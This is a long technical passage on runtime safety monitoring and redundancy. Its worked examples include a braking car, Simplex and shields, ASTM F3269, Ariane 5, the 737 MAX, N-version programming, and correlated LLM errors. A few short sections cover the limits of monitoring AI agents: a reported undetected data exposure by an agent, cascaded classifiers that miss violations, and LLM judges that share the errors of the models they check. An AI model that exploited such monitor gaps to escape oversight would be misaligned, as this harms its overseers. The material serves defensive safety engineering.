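A property monitor checks the requirement itself. In the car, it would calculate the stopping distance and raise an alarm if the obstacle is closer than that. An assumption monitor checks a condition that the proof relies on, such as the data being at most 0.1 s old. A novelty monitor, or out-of-distribution detector, measures how much an input differs from a neural network's training data.

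| Monitor | Alarm in the braking car | Meaning of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The obstacle is closer than the stopping distance | A collision may already be unavoidable |
| Assumption | The newest reading is more than 0.1 s old | The proof doesn't apply, but the car may still stop in time |
| Novelty | The image is unlike the training images | The network may be less accurate than usual |

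Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, point out that an unfamiliar image of a stop sign isn't enough to tell whether a proof of collision safety still applies. The braking proof, for example, relies on an assumption about the distance error, not about the image.

Suppose a neural network estimates distance from camera images. A lorry with a mural on its back triggers the novelty monitor, but the network's estimate is only 0.4 m too long, which is within the error the proof allows, so the proof still applies. Later, someone bumps the camera so that it points slightly too low, and every obstacle appears 5 m further away than it is. The proof no longer applies, but the novelty monitor doesn't trigger because the images look ordinary.

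Engineers can check how well a novelty alarm predicts a broken assumption by measuring how often the error exceeds the assumed limit of 1 m with and without an alarm. If it does so in 8% of the images that raise an alarm and 0.1% of the others, an alarm is a good reason for caution, but the assumption still holds in 92% of the images that raise one.

A monitor can check the age of data with only a clock, but to check the sensor's error it would need the true distance, which the car doesn't have. *Science of Safe AI* names this lack of ground truth during operation as a general limit of runtime monitoring.

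### A monitor for one assumption

In symbols, a conditional guarantee is A ⇒ G ("if A, then G"). Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add a monitor to obtain a stronger statement:

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ alarm)

The program then either works correctly or raises an alarm. Their example is a program that adds up the distance travelled from a stream of GPS points. Each line should contain one point, given as a time, a latitude and a longitude. The monitor checks that latitudes are between −90 and 90, longitudes are between −180 and 180, and times never decrease. It runs inside the program, so it receives the numbers only after a standard software library has read them.

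The researchers wrote two versions of the program, one that reads number by number and one that reads line by line, and the same monitor works with both. They also checked before deployment that no input in the correct format can cause an alarm. The opposite check, that every input in the wrong format causes an alarm, fails.

Suppose a new sensor adds the altitude to each point and sends "100 48.1 11.5 520" followed by "101 48.2 11.6 521". The version that reads number by number takes 520 as the next time and 101 as the next latitude. Since a latitude can't be above 90, the monitor raises an alarm. The other version ignores the fourth number in each line and calculates the correct distance.

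Suppose the sensor stops sending line breaks. The version that reads number by number still works. The other version treats the whole stream as one line, uses the first point and ignores the rest. It computes the wrong distance but raises no alarm, because every number that reached the monitor was valid. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest having the sensor send the number of points at the end, so that the monitor can detect missing ones. They also propose calculating which wrong inputs a monitor would miss, but consider it harder to determine which of those do harm.

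An assumption can also become false after a program has acted on it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews telecommunication networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. One controller may use more of a resource to improve speed while another reduces that resource to save energy, though each decision is reasonable on its own. Belter and Głąbowski propose that the network store every decision with its assumptions and recheck the decision when an assumption changes. This would address the kind of error behind the AWS outage, in which a program acted on an outdated check. The proposal has only an initial design so far, and they found no existing mechanism that does this for a whole network.

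### Combining confidence in several assumptions

Many assumptions don't allow a yes-or-no check. A monitor can only estimate how likely it is that the road provides enough grip. Ruchkin and colleagues call such an estimate a confidence, and their method combines several of them in three steps:

1. Engineers verify the system and write down which assumptions are sufficient for safety. For the car, the formula is "accurate sensor ∧ fresh data ∧ enough grip". If the car had two sensors and needed only one, the formula would start with "sensor 1 accurate ∨ sensor 2 accurate", where ∨ means "or".
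2. They build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. In a calibrated monitor, the assumption holds in 90% of the cases in which the monitor reports 0.9.
3. They combine the confidences with a rule that suits the formula.

To calibrate a monitor, the researchers take recorded runs in which they know whether the assumption held, and fit two constants, c and d. The corrected confidence is then

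m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c × ln(m / (1 − m)) + d))

where m is the monitor's original output. With c = −1 and d = 0, nothing changes. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, an exaggerated 0.99 becomes 0.91.

Suppose the car's monitors report confidences of 0.99 for the sensor, 0.95 for the data age and 0.98 for the grip. If the three assumptions are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.922. Without independence, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.08, so the probability that all three hold is at least 0.92. It is also at most 0.95, the lowest of the three confidences.

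Assuming independence makes little difference in this example because the confidences are high. With three confidences of 0.7, the product is 0.34, but the guaranteed minimum is 0.10. Both calculations require the confidences to be correct. If the true chance of enough grip is 0.80 instead of 0.98, the guaranteed minimum falls from 0.92 to 0.74.

Averaging the confidences can overstate the chance that all the assumptions hold. If one assumption has a 0.99 chance of holding and another has a 0.01 chance, the average is 0.5, but both hold at most 1% of the time. In the researchers' main comparison, multiplying the confidences did better than taking a weighted average on every measure.

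The method was tested on two simulated systems with neural controllers. The first is the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must climb out of a valley by first driving up the opposite slope to gain speed. A run counts as safe if the car reaches the top within 110 steps. The proof assumes suitable starting conditions and the less steep of two possible hills. The second system is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 m from it for the next 30 seconds. The proof assumes a suitable position and heading, and a vehicle that moves as its model predicts. In about a third of runs, a fin got stuck, which violated the assumption about movement.

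The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety in 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. The ranking score is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the reported confidence and the actual frequency of safety.

| Measure | State monitor | Model monitor | Product of both |
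|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, ranking score | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Mountain car, calibration error | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Underwater vehicle, ranking score | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Underwater vehicle, calibration error | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The combination clearly helped the mountain car but added little to the better of the underwater vehicle's two monitors. When the assumptions failed, the car was still safe 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. These figures are low partly by design, because the researchers looked for assumptions whose failure usually leads to harm. If they had proved safety only for perfect sensors, the assumption would almost always be false on a real machine, and the alarm would sound almost constantly.

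For a safety system, overconfidence is the more serious error. In the worst range of confidences, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points on both systems. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious solved this for the underwater vehicle but barely helped the mountain car, where confidences above 90% became less reliable. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore suggest using such monitors for early warnings, not for final decisions about safety. Their proofs about the size of the error cover only two assumptions at a time.

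### Simplex and shields

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller that engineers cannot verify with a simple, verifiable backup. A monitor watches the system, and a switch determines which controller's commands reach the machine. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about an aviation standard, traces the name to 1998 work by Seto and colleagues.

According to *Certified Control* (2021), engineers determine when the system should switch by first calculating the recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The advanced controller may do anything inside this region, and the backup takes over at its edge. For our car with perfect data, the region contains every state at least v²/16 metres from the obstacle, which is 25 m at 20 m/s. The braking rule is a Simplex switch whose 28 m threshold includes allowances for old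 data and sensor error.

The proof covers the monitor, the switch and the backup, but not the advanced controller. This makes Simplex attractive for neural networks, since engineers can replace the network without redoing the proof, as long as the new network can't drive the car out of the region before the switch can react.

*Certified Control* gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a complex controller for normal flight and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747 to keep the aircraft within the limits of that design. On US Air Force F-16s, the unverified controller is the pilot. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes how automatic ground-collision avoidance lets the pilot fly until impact with the ground is imminent. The autopilot then takes over, and returns control once the flight path is clear of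 terrain. The backup manoeuvre is a fixed roll and pull, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

Shields, such as those that Cano Córdoba and colleagues built for late data, check each command before it takes effect. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and its neural network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for half a second. The car would cover 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s, from which it needs 27.6 m to stop. The shield allows the command if the obstacle is 40 m away, because 29.75 m would remain, but at 30 m only 19.75 m would remain, so it blocks the command and brakes instead. Unlike a Simplex switch, a shield can keep the network in control and correct one command at a time. But it has to predict the effect of each command, so it needs an accurate model of the car.

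*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes software that checks an advanced controller's commands before the machine carries them out. At each step, the controller proposes a sequence of future commands. The software simulates the sequence and stores it only if it leads to a state in which the backup controller is safe. If a later proposal fails this test, the machine carries out the stored sequence and then switches permanently to the backup. The machine therefore always has a sequence available that has passed the test. The proof applies to deterministic systems, in which the current state and the command determine what happens next.

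The online shop's refund check is also a shield. It blocks any payment above 200 dollars, and the agent can carry on with its other work. The check needs no backup controller because refusing a payment is safe for the shop.

### The deadline for an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if detection, switching and the backup's manoeuvre all finish before harm becomes unavoidable. For the car, the distance to the obstacle when the fault begins must be at least

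v × (detection time + switching time) + v² / (2a)

Suppose the network stops responding to obstacles. The monitor waits for three suspicious readings in a row, which takes up to 0.3 s, and switching takes another 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, the car covers 8 m in that time and needs 25 m to stop, so the fault must begin at least 33 m from the obstacle. If it begins at 25 m, the monitor still detects it correctly, but the backup doesn't start braking until 17 m, and the car hits the obstacle at √(400 − 2 × 8 × 17) = 11.3 m/s, or 41 km/h.

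As with missed heartbeats, waiting for several suspicious readings makes false alarms rarer but delays the response. Here the vehicle travels another 4 m during the extra 0.2 s.

Assumption monitors can make the deadline easier to meet because they can raise an alarm before an obstacle appears. On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s², the 28 m threshold is too short at 20 m/s. If a monitor detects the poor grip early, the car can slow to 15 m/s. It then needs 22.5 m to stop, plus 1.5 m for old data and 1 m for sensor error. The total is 25 m, so the 28 m threshold is sufficient again and the car can keep driving.

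Software has deadlines too, though they are easier to overlook. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that an AI agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data in March 2026, and that nobody caught it for two hours. Stopping the agent then can't recall data that someone has already copied. A monitor that reviews refunds every night finds a forged one after the bank has paid. Checks on irreversible actions should therefore run before the action, as a shield does.

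Srikumar and Nguyen argue that such restrictions are not enough on their own, because they work only for failures that someone predicted. That is a good reason to use a monitor as well as restrictions. A daily refund limit caps the loss from an unknown trick, and a monitor gives the shop a chance to discover the trick before the next day.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

Suppose the proof's assumptions fail on 1 trip in 1,000, and a monitor catches 95% of these failures in time but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. That leaves 1 trip in 20,000 unprotected (0.001 × 0.05). The monitor also causes about 10 needless stops per 1,000 trips, so about one alarm in twelve is justified.

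Engineers can usually make a monitor more or less sensitive. The table compares this monitor with two others, for a million trips with 1,000 failures.

| Failures caught in time | False alarms | Unprotected trips | Needless stops | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44% |
| 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 2% |

A needless stop can itself cause a crash, so the most sensitive monitor isn't necessarily the safest. Compared with having no monitor, the one in the middle row prevents 950 unprotected trips but causes 9,990 needless stops. It reduces crashes only if a needless stop is less than about a tenth as dangerous as an unprotected trip. Moving to the bottom row prevents another 40 unprotected trips but causes about 40,000 more needless stops, which is worthwhile only if a needless stop is less than a thousandth as dangerous.

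The percentages above are per trip, while developers often measure errors per image or reading. A monitor that runs ten times a second performs 12,000 checks in a 20-minute trip. To raise a false alarm on only 1% of trips, it can raise only about one per 1.2 million checks.

With AI agents, false alarms take up people's time. Srikumar and Nguyen compare the people who review these alarms to cybersecurity analysts, who receive thousands of alerts a day. Many of those alerts are false, analysts routinely miss important ones, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. A bank's compliance alerts would be harder to review, because the reviewer needs to understand the case as well as the alert.

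Monitoring also takes computing power. Anthropic runs classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' output, which once added 23% to the computing needed. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough one only on the small share that the light check flags. But violations that the light check misses never reach the thorough one. If the light check catches 97% of violations and the thorough one confirms 98% of those, together they catch 95%.

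### The FAME trial

The figures of 95% and 1% were invented, but a test from October 2025 gives an idea of what is realistic. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) presents FAME, a method that turns written safety rules into small monitoring programs, and tests it on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 m ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

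In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor raised no false alarms. Another 100 scenarios had rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, and the network broke the rule in 31 of them without any error message. The monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures it caught, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the network missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area.

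These are good results from a small sample. Yang and Wang calculate that the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%, with 95% confidence. By the same method, the monitor could be missing up to about 21% of failures. If both rates were that high, a million trips like those in the table would include about 214 unprotected trips and 36,000 needless stops.

Although there were only two misses, they are worrying because in both the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule about confidence had nothing to detect. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a pedestrian as a statue. The car can't check this rule on the road, because it would need to know which objects are pedestrians. But the rule can be useful for testing and retraining the network on images that people have labelled.

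The trial counted alarms, not successful stops. Our car needs 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, so when a pedestrian comes within 30 m, a quarter of a second is left for detection and switching. At 10 m/s, 2.4 seconds are left, which is far more feasible. The trial took place in a simulator, as did the fog and rain tests by Miao and colleagues, and Yang and Wang acknowledge that their results depend on how realistic the simulator and its scenarios are.

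### What ASTM F3269 requires

ASTM published the standard F3269 in 2017 and its current edition in 2021. The standard describes how an unmanned aircraft can use an unverified function, such as a neural autopilot, by surrounding it with verified parts. These are an input manager that checks data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more backups. Some of the standard's rules are mandatory and others are recommendations.

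| Mandatory | Recommended |
|---|---|
| Quantify all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery | Keep the rate of false alarms acceptable |
| Fly only where both a monitor and a backup work | Avoid frequent switching back and forth |
| Check data from unverified sources before using it | Consider whether the backups will be available |
| Give the backup only checked data | Don't use a monitor to make up for a badly designed main function |
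| Detect and handle failures of the monitor, switch and backup | Add safety margins |

The second mandatory rule has a formula. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the sets of situations in which each backup works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, the aircraft may use the unverified function only in

(R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

where ∪ combines sets and ∩ keeps what they have in common. Suppose a drone's only backup can land it in winds of up to 12 m/s, and its only monitor needs daylight. The drone may then fly only by day and in winds of up to 12 m/s. Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, recommend closing any gaps with new monitors and backups, or otherwise forbidding flight in those situations.

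If a failure of the autopilot could cause a crash, the monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the standard that the autopilot would have had to meet on its own. This moves the work of verification from the autopilot to parts that are simple enough to verify.

ASTM F3269 sets no maximum rate for missed or false alarms. It only recommends that the specification for the whole aircraft set a false-alarm rate, so an aircraft that abandoned one flight in ten because of false alarms could comply. A buyer of a drone that follows F3269 still needs to know both error rates and the conditions in which the manufacturer measured them.

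### When the monitor reads the same false input

A monitor that relies on the controller's data can fail together with the controller. If a car's distance sensor overstates by 5 m and an obstacle is 28 m away, the controller and the monitor both receive a reading of 33 m. The monitor then confirms that the car has enough room.

An independent sensor can reveal such an error even though the true distance remains unknown. Suppose the car has a radar and a camera, each assumed accurate to within 1 m. Their readings can differ by at most 2 m if both assumptions hold. If the radar gives 33 m and the camera 28 m, at least one of the two assumptions is false. The readings don't reveal which, but the car can act on the shorter distance. It then stops in time if either sensor meets its assumption, but it brakes needlessly when one of them reads too short.

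ASTM requires a related check, in which the input manager compares independent measurements with a model of how the aircraft can move. Like the plausibility checks on the car's distance readings, it catches sudden jumps but can miss an error that grows slowly. Two independent sensors can also fail together for the same reason, such as heavy snow.

The monitor also has to work. A program that compares two numbers is short enough to verify completely, unlike the neural network that produces one of them. But verifying the monitor is enough only if its inputs don't pass through unverified software first. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns against placing the monitor inside the unverified function, where the two share steps such as preparing the sensor data. Engineers who do this have to either verify the whole function to the monitor's standard or accept a monitor no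 more reliable than the function.

Some conditions can't be checked by comparing two numbers. To check whether the network has overlooked a pedestrian, a monitor has to recognise pedestrians, which probably requires another neural network. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* adds that choosing what to do under uncertainty can be so complex that the safety system becomes at least as hard to verify as the function it protects. Small verified monitors are therefore more convincing for distances, speeds, delays and amounts of money than for the content of images and text, where people most want a monitor.

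### When there is no safe state

A backup needs a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. A car can reach one by stopping off the road, but not by stopping in the fast lane of a motorway or in a junction, as Waymo cars did in San Francisco during the power cut. An aircraft can't stop until it has landed, so its backup has to keep it flying until then.

ASTM defines a safe state only as one within acceptable limits, and the designer chooses the limits. In the German Aerospace Center's project for low-altitude cargo drones, for example, the safety system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it can't reach a populated area. This protects people on the ground, even if it means losing the drone and its cargo.

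Sometimes the backup depends on the part that has failed. If a car's only fallback is to ask a remote employee for help, it has none when the mobile network is down. Designers usually address this by keeping a fallback on board that starts when heartbeats from the remote centre stop arriving. The stored escape plan described above can be that fallback, since the car calculates it before anything goes wrong.

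The fallback can be a full stop, but Yang and Wang also describe switching to a second component and continuing with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. Driving slowly restores much of the guarantee for our car. At 10 m/s it needs only 6.25 m to stop and covers 1 m while its data ages. With the threshold still at 28 m, the sensor could overstate the distance by more than 20 m and the car would still stop in time. A slow car can still obstruct traffic or get hit from behind, but it can usually reach a better place to stop.

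Local fallbacks have limits too. An escape plan that ends on the hard shoulder is useless if a broken-down lorry is already there, and a car whose cameras have all failed can't see the lorry. ASTM's standard describes a case where the backup takes over correctly but can't keep the aircraft within its limits, and classifies this as a failure of the whole safety system. The only protection is to avoid situations the backup can't handle. For a car, that could mean not entering a long tunnel with nowhere to pull over.

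A safe state is usually easier to find for software agents. A shop, for example, can hold a doubtful refund until someone has looked at it. But stopping an agent can still cause harm. If a monitor halts one that is moving customer records between two databases, some records may end up in neither. The agent's tools should either complete each record's move or undo it, so the monitor can stop the agent at any point without losing data.

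## Redundancy and shared failures

Redundancy means giving several components a task that one could do, so that the system still works when one of them fails. If the braking car has three distance sensors, for example, its proof no longer needs one particular sensor to be accurate to within 1 m. It needs only two of the three to be that accurate. Engineers can add redundancy in several ways:

- Identical copies, such as three radars of the same model. They protect against random faults, such as a broken cable.
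- Independently designed versions, such as a radar, a camera and a laser scanner, or three programs that separate teams wrote from one specification. They also protect against design errors, provided the designers make different ones.
- Physical cross-checks, which compare one quantity with another through the laws of motion, such as the car's distance readings with its wheel speed. They need no second distance sensor but, like the plausibility checks described earlier, they miss constant errors.

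### Two-out-of-three voting

The car can combine three distance readings by using the middle one. Suppose two sensors are accurate to within 1 m and the third is faulty. The middle reading either comes from an accurate sensor or lies between the two accurate readings, so it is within 1 m of the true distance in both cases. The braking proof therefore still applies with its threshold of 28 m.

Suppose each sensor fails on a given trip with probability p = 0.001. The vote can go wrong if at least two fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of this is

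3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

Now suppose 10% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as heavy snow or a bug in their software. This common-cause failure occurs with probability 0.0001. The remaining failures are independent and add only 3 × 0.0009² ≈ 0.0000024. The total is about 1 in 10,000, and the shared cause accounts for 98% of it. The table gives the number of failed votes per million trips.

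| Share of failures with a common cause | One sensor | Three sensors | Five sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 102 | 100 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With a shared fraction of 10%, adding two more sensors makes almost no difference, while reducing that fraction to 1% makes three sensors about eight times as reliable. Engineers should therefore look for anything the sensors have in common, such as a power supply or a mounting bracket. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one vibration mode affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

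### Components that send conflicting values

In the car, one processor collects the readings and picks the middle value. That processor could fail too, so critical systems often have several computers that each make the decision. A faulty component may then send different values to different computers, which is an example of a Byzantine fault.

Suppose computer A sends the command "brake" or "continue" to computers B and C, which can then exchange messages. Any one of the three may be faulty. If B and C both work, they must do the same thing, and if A works, every other working computer must do what A said. No protocol can guarantee this, because B can't distinguish between two situations:

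- A works and sends "brake" to both. C is faulty and reports to B that it received "continue".
- A is faulty and sends "brake" to B and "continue" to C. C works and reports to B that it received "continue".

In the first situation B has to brake, because A works. B receives the same messages in the second situation, so it brakes there too. But the same argument with B and C exchanged shows that C must continue in the second situation, so two working computers do different things. More rounds of messages don't help, since the faulty computer can always send what B or C would receive in the other situation.

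A fourth computer, D, solves the problem. B, C and D send each other the values they received from A, and each follows the majority of its three values. If A works and C is faulty, B and D each have at least two correct values. If A is faulty, the other three all work and end up with the same three values, so they make the same decision.

Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement despite f Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 computers if messages carry no signatures. If 3f computers were enough, three computers could each simulate f of them and reach agreement despite one Byzantine fault, which is impossible.

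With signatures, C can't invent a command from A, so B can tell the two situations apart. Fewer computers are then enough, as long as messages arrive within a known time. The shop's refund ledger has no such time limit and still needs 3f + 1 servers. With n servers, it can't wait for more than n − f votes, because f servers may never answer. Any two groups of n − f servers have at least n − 2f in common, and at least one of these must work correctly, so n − 2f must be greater than f. Five servers can tolerate two crashes but only one Byzantine fault.

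### Estimating the state when some sensors are under attack

Machines usually measure several quantities, and physics connects them. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, worked out when this is enough to recover the true state despite an attack. They describe the machine with two equations:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t)

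Here x is the state (such as position and speed), u contains the commands, and y contains the sensor readings. The matrices A, B and C describe the machine. The attacker chooses a, which can change the readings of up to s sensors by any amount. A system is observable if its readings over time determine its state.

Shoukry and Tabuada proved that, when at most s sensors are attacked, the readings determine both the state and the attack if and only if the system stays observable after losing any 2s sensors. Suppose two different states could explain the same readings, each with its own set of up to s attacked sensors. The two sets together contain at most 2s sensors. All the others are unattacked in both explanations, so they can't distinguish between the two states, which is impossible if they are enough to determine the state. Conversely, if the sensors outside some set of 2s can't distinguish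 between two states, an attacker can make half of that set fit the wrong state, and nobody can tell which half was attacked.

Recovery is therefore impossible if the attacker controls at least half of the sensors. It may also be impossible if the attacker controls fewer. Suppose the car has two distance sensors and a wheel-speed sensor, and an attacker adds 5 m to one of the distances. One sensor reports 33 m and the other 28 m, and both readings fall by 2 m every 0.1 s, as the wheel speed predicts. The car can detect the attack but can't determine which distance is right. The condition for s = 1 fails because removing both distance sensors leaves only the speed, but it would hold with a third distance sensor.

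The theorem assumes an exact linear model, no noise in the uncompromised sensors, and an attacker who can't switch to other sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, justifies the last assumption on the grounds that taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than a control step. Checking the condition can also take a lot of computation. With 20 sensors and s = 3, there are 38,760 ways to remove six sensors.

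### Two units with the same software on Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. The rocket had two inertial reference systems to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other running on standby. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two systems had identical hardware and software.

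The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5's path made the number larger than that, so the conversion caused an error. The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit had shut down for the same reason at most 72 milliseconds earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the active unit as flight data.

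The shutdown rule was reasonable for random hardware faults, since the other unit would normally still work. But this fault was a design error, so the rule shut down two units with working hardware. A third copy would have failed too, because it would have had the same error.

The calculation that caused the error helped to align the unit before launch. It wasn't needed after lift-off, but it kept running for a while because of a requirement from Ariane 4. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that physical limits or large margins made an error impossible.

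A second team writing its own version of the software might have made the same mistake, because the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification. A formal proof could also have missed it. To prove that the conversion never fails, a verifier needs a maximum for the number, and engineers who took that maximum from Ariane 4 would have got a proof that held only for Ariane 4. A simulated flight with the real units would have revealed the problem. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* announced such simulations and a review of how the rocket's systems handle double failures.

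### One of two sensors on the Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the aircraft. But MCAS, a flight-control function that pushes the nose down when this angle is too large, used only one.

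The official Indonesian investigation, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that the left sensor's readings were 21° too high. The aircraft's two flight-control computers alternate control between flights, and each reads the sensor on its own side. The left computer is in control after power-up, so it activated MCAS repeatedly, although the right sensor's readings would not have triggered it. A proof that MCAS moves the nose down whenever the reading it receives exceeds the threshold would have been valid throughout the flight.

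Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "Major", a category that allows up to one failure per 100,000 flight hours and didn't require a second sensor. The next category, "Hazardous", allows one per 10 million flight hours, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimated that sensors on the 737 MAX had failed about once per million flight hours, so a single sensor met the first limit but not the second.

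The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would counteract the movement quickly, but its analysis didn't adequately consider repeated activations. Boeing had also raised the maximum horizontal stabilizer movement per MCAS activation from 0.6° to 2.5°, so two activations without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit. On the previous flight, which had the same faulty sensor, the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution, which was to switch off the electric trim. They landed safely.

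That flight suggests that comparing the two sensors would have helped. The comparison couldn't have shown which sensor was right, but MCAS could have switched itself off when they disagreed by 21°, and the pilots could have flown without it. The sensors disagreed even more in the second 737 MAX crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, when the flight recorder showed 74.5° on the left and 15.3° on the right.

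### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Identical radars or processors wear out at different times, so having several copies protects well against wear. Software doesn't wear out, and identical copies contain the same bugs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore cautions that the success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority's result. The usual reliability calculation assumes that the programs fail independently.

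To test this assumption, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the task. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

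Six of the programs never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed together. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs where version 8, from Virginia, failed. If their failures had been independent, we would expect them to share less than one.

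About half of the 45 faults appeared in at least two programs. In one, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This would be correct with unlimited precision, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and the cosines of 0° and 0.6° differ by only 0.00005. Others forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

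Knight and Leveson note that their results don't show that diverse versions are useless. Their published counts allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If we choose three of the 27 programs at random, at least two of them fail on the same test about 37 times per million tests on average, while a single program chosen at random fails about 702 times. Voting therefore reduces failures by a factor of about 19, whereas independent failures would imply a factor of more than 600. The factor of 19 overstates the typical benefit, because version 22 alone caused half of all failures and two better programs can usually outvote it. The improvement is smaller relative to the median program, which failed only 97 times.

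Defenders of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment does warrant some caution, because the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop their software would do little to prevent shared faults.

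Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently at the failure rates life-critical systems need. Engineers would expect to run a system that fails once in a billion hours for more than 100,000 years before seeing one failure. A company that claims such a rate for three voting programs therefore relies on an assumption of independence that it can't test.

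The other objection used to be cost, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeats the 1986 experiment with 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Groups of three voting programs were more reliable on average than single programs, but this doesn't guarantee that a particular group has no shared bug.

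### Language models that make the same mistakes

A shop might show three language models a photo of a vase and pay if two of them find damage. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses hundreds of models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models that are both wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A vote among more accurate models therefore corrects a smaller share of their mistakes than one might expect.

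Shared failures also affect models that check other models. A checker accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves. On a yes-or-no question such as "is the vase damaged?", two models that are both wrong always agree, so the relevant measure is how often they fail on the same photo.

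For numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much correlation reduces the value of extra answers. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) uses it for repeated attempts at mathematics problems:

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

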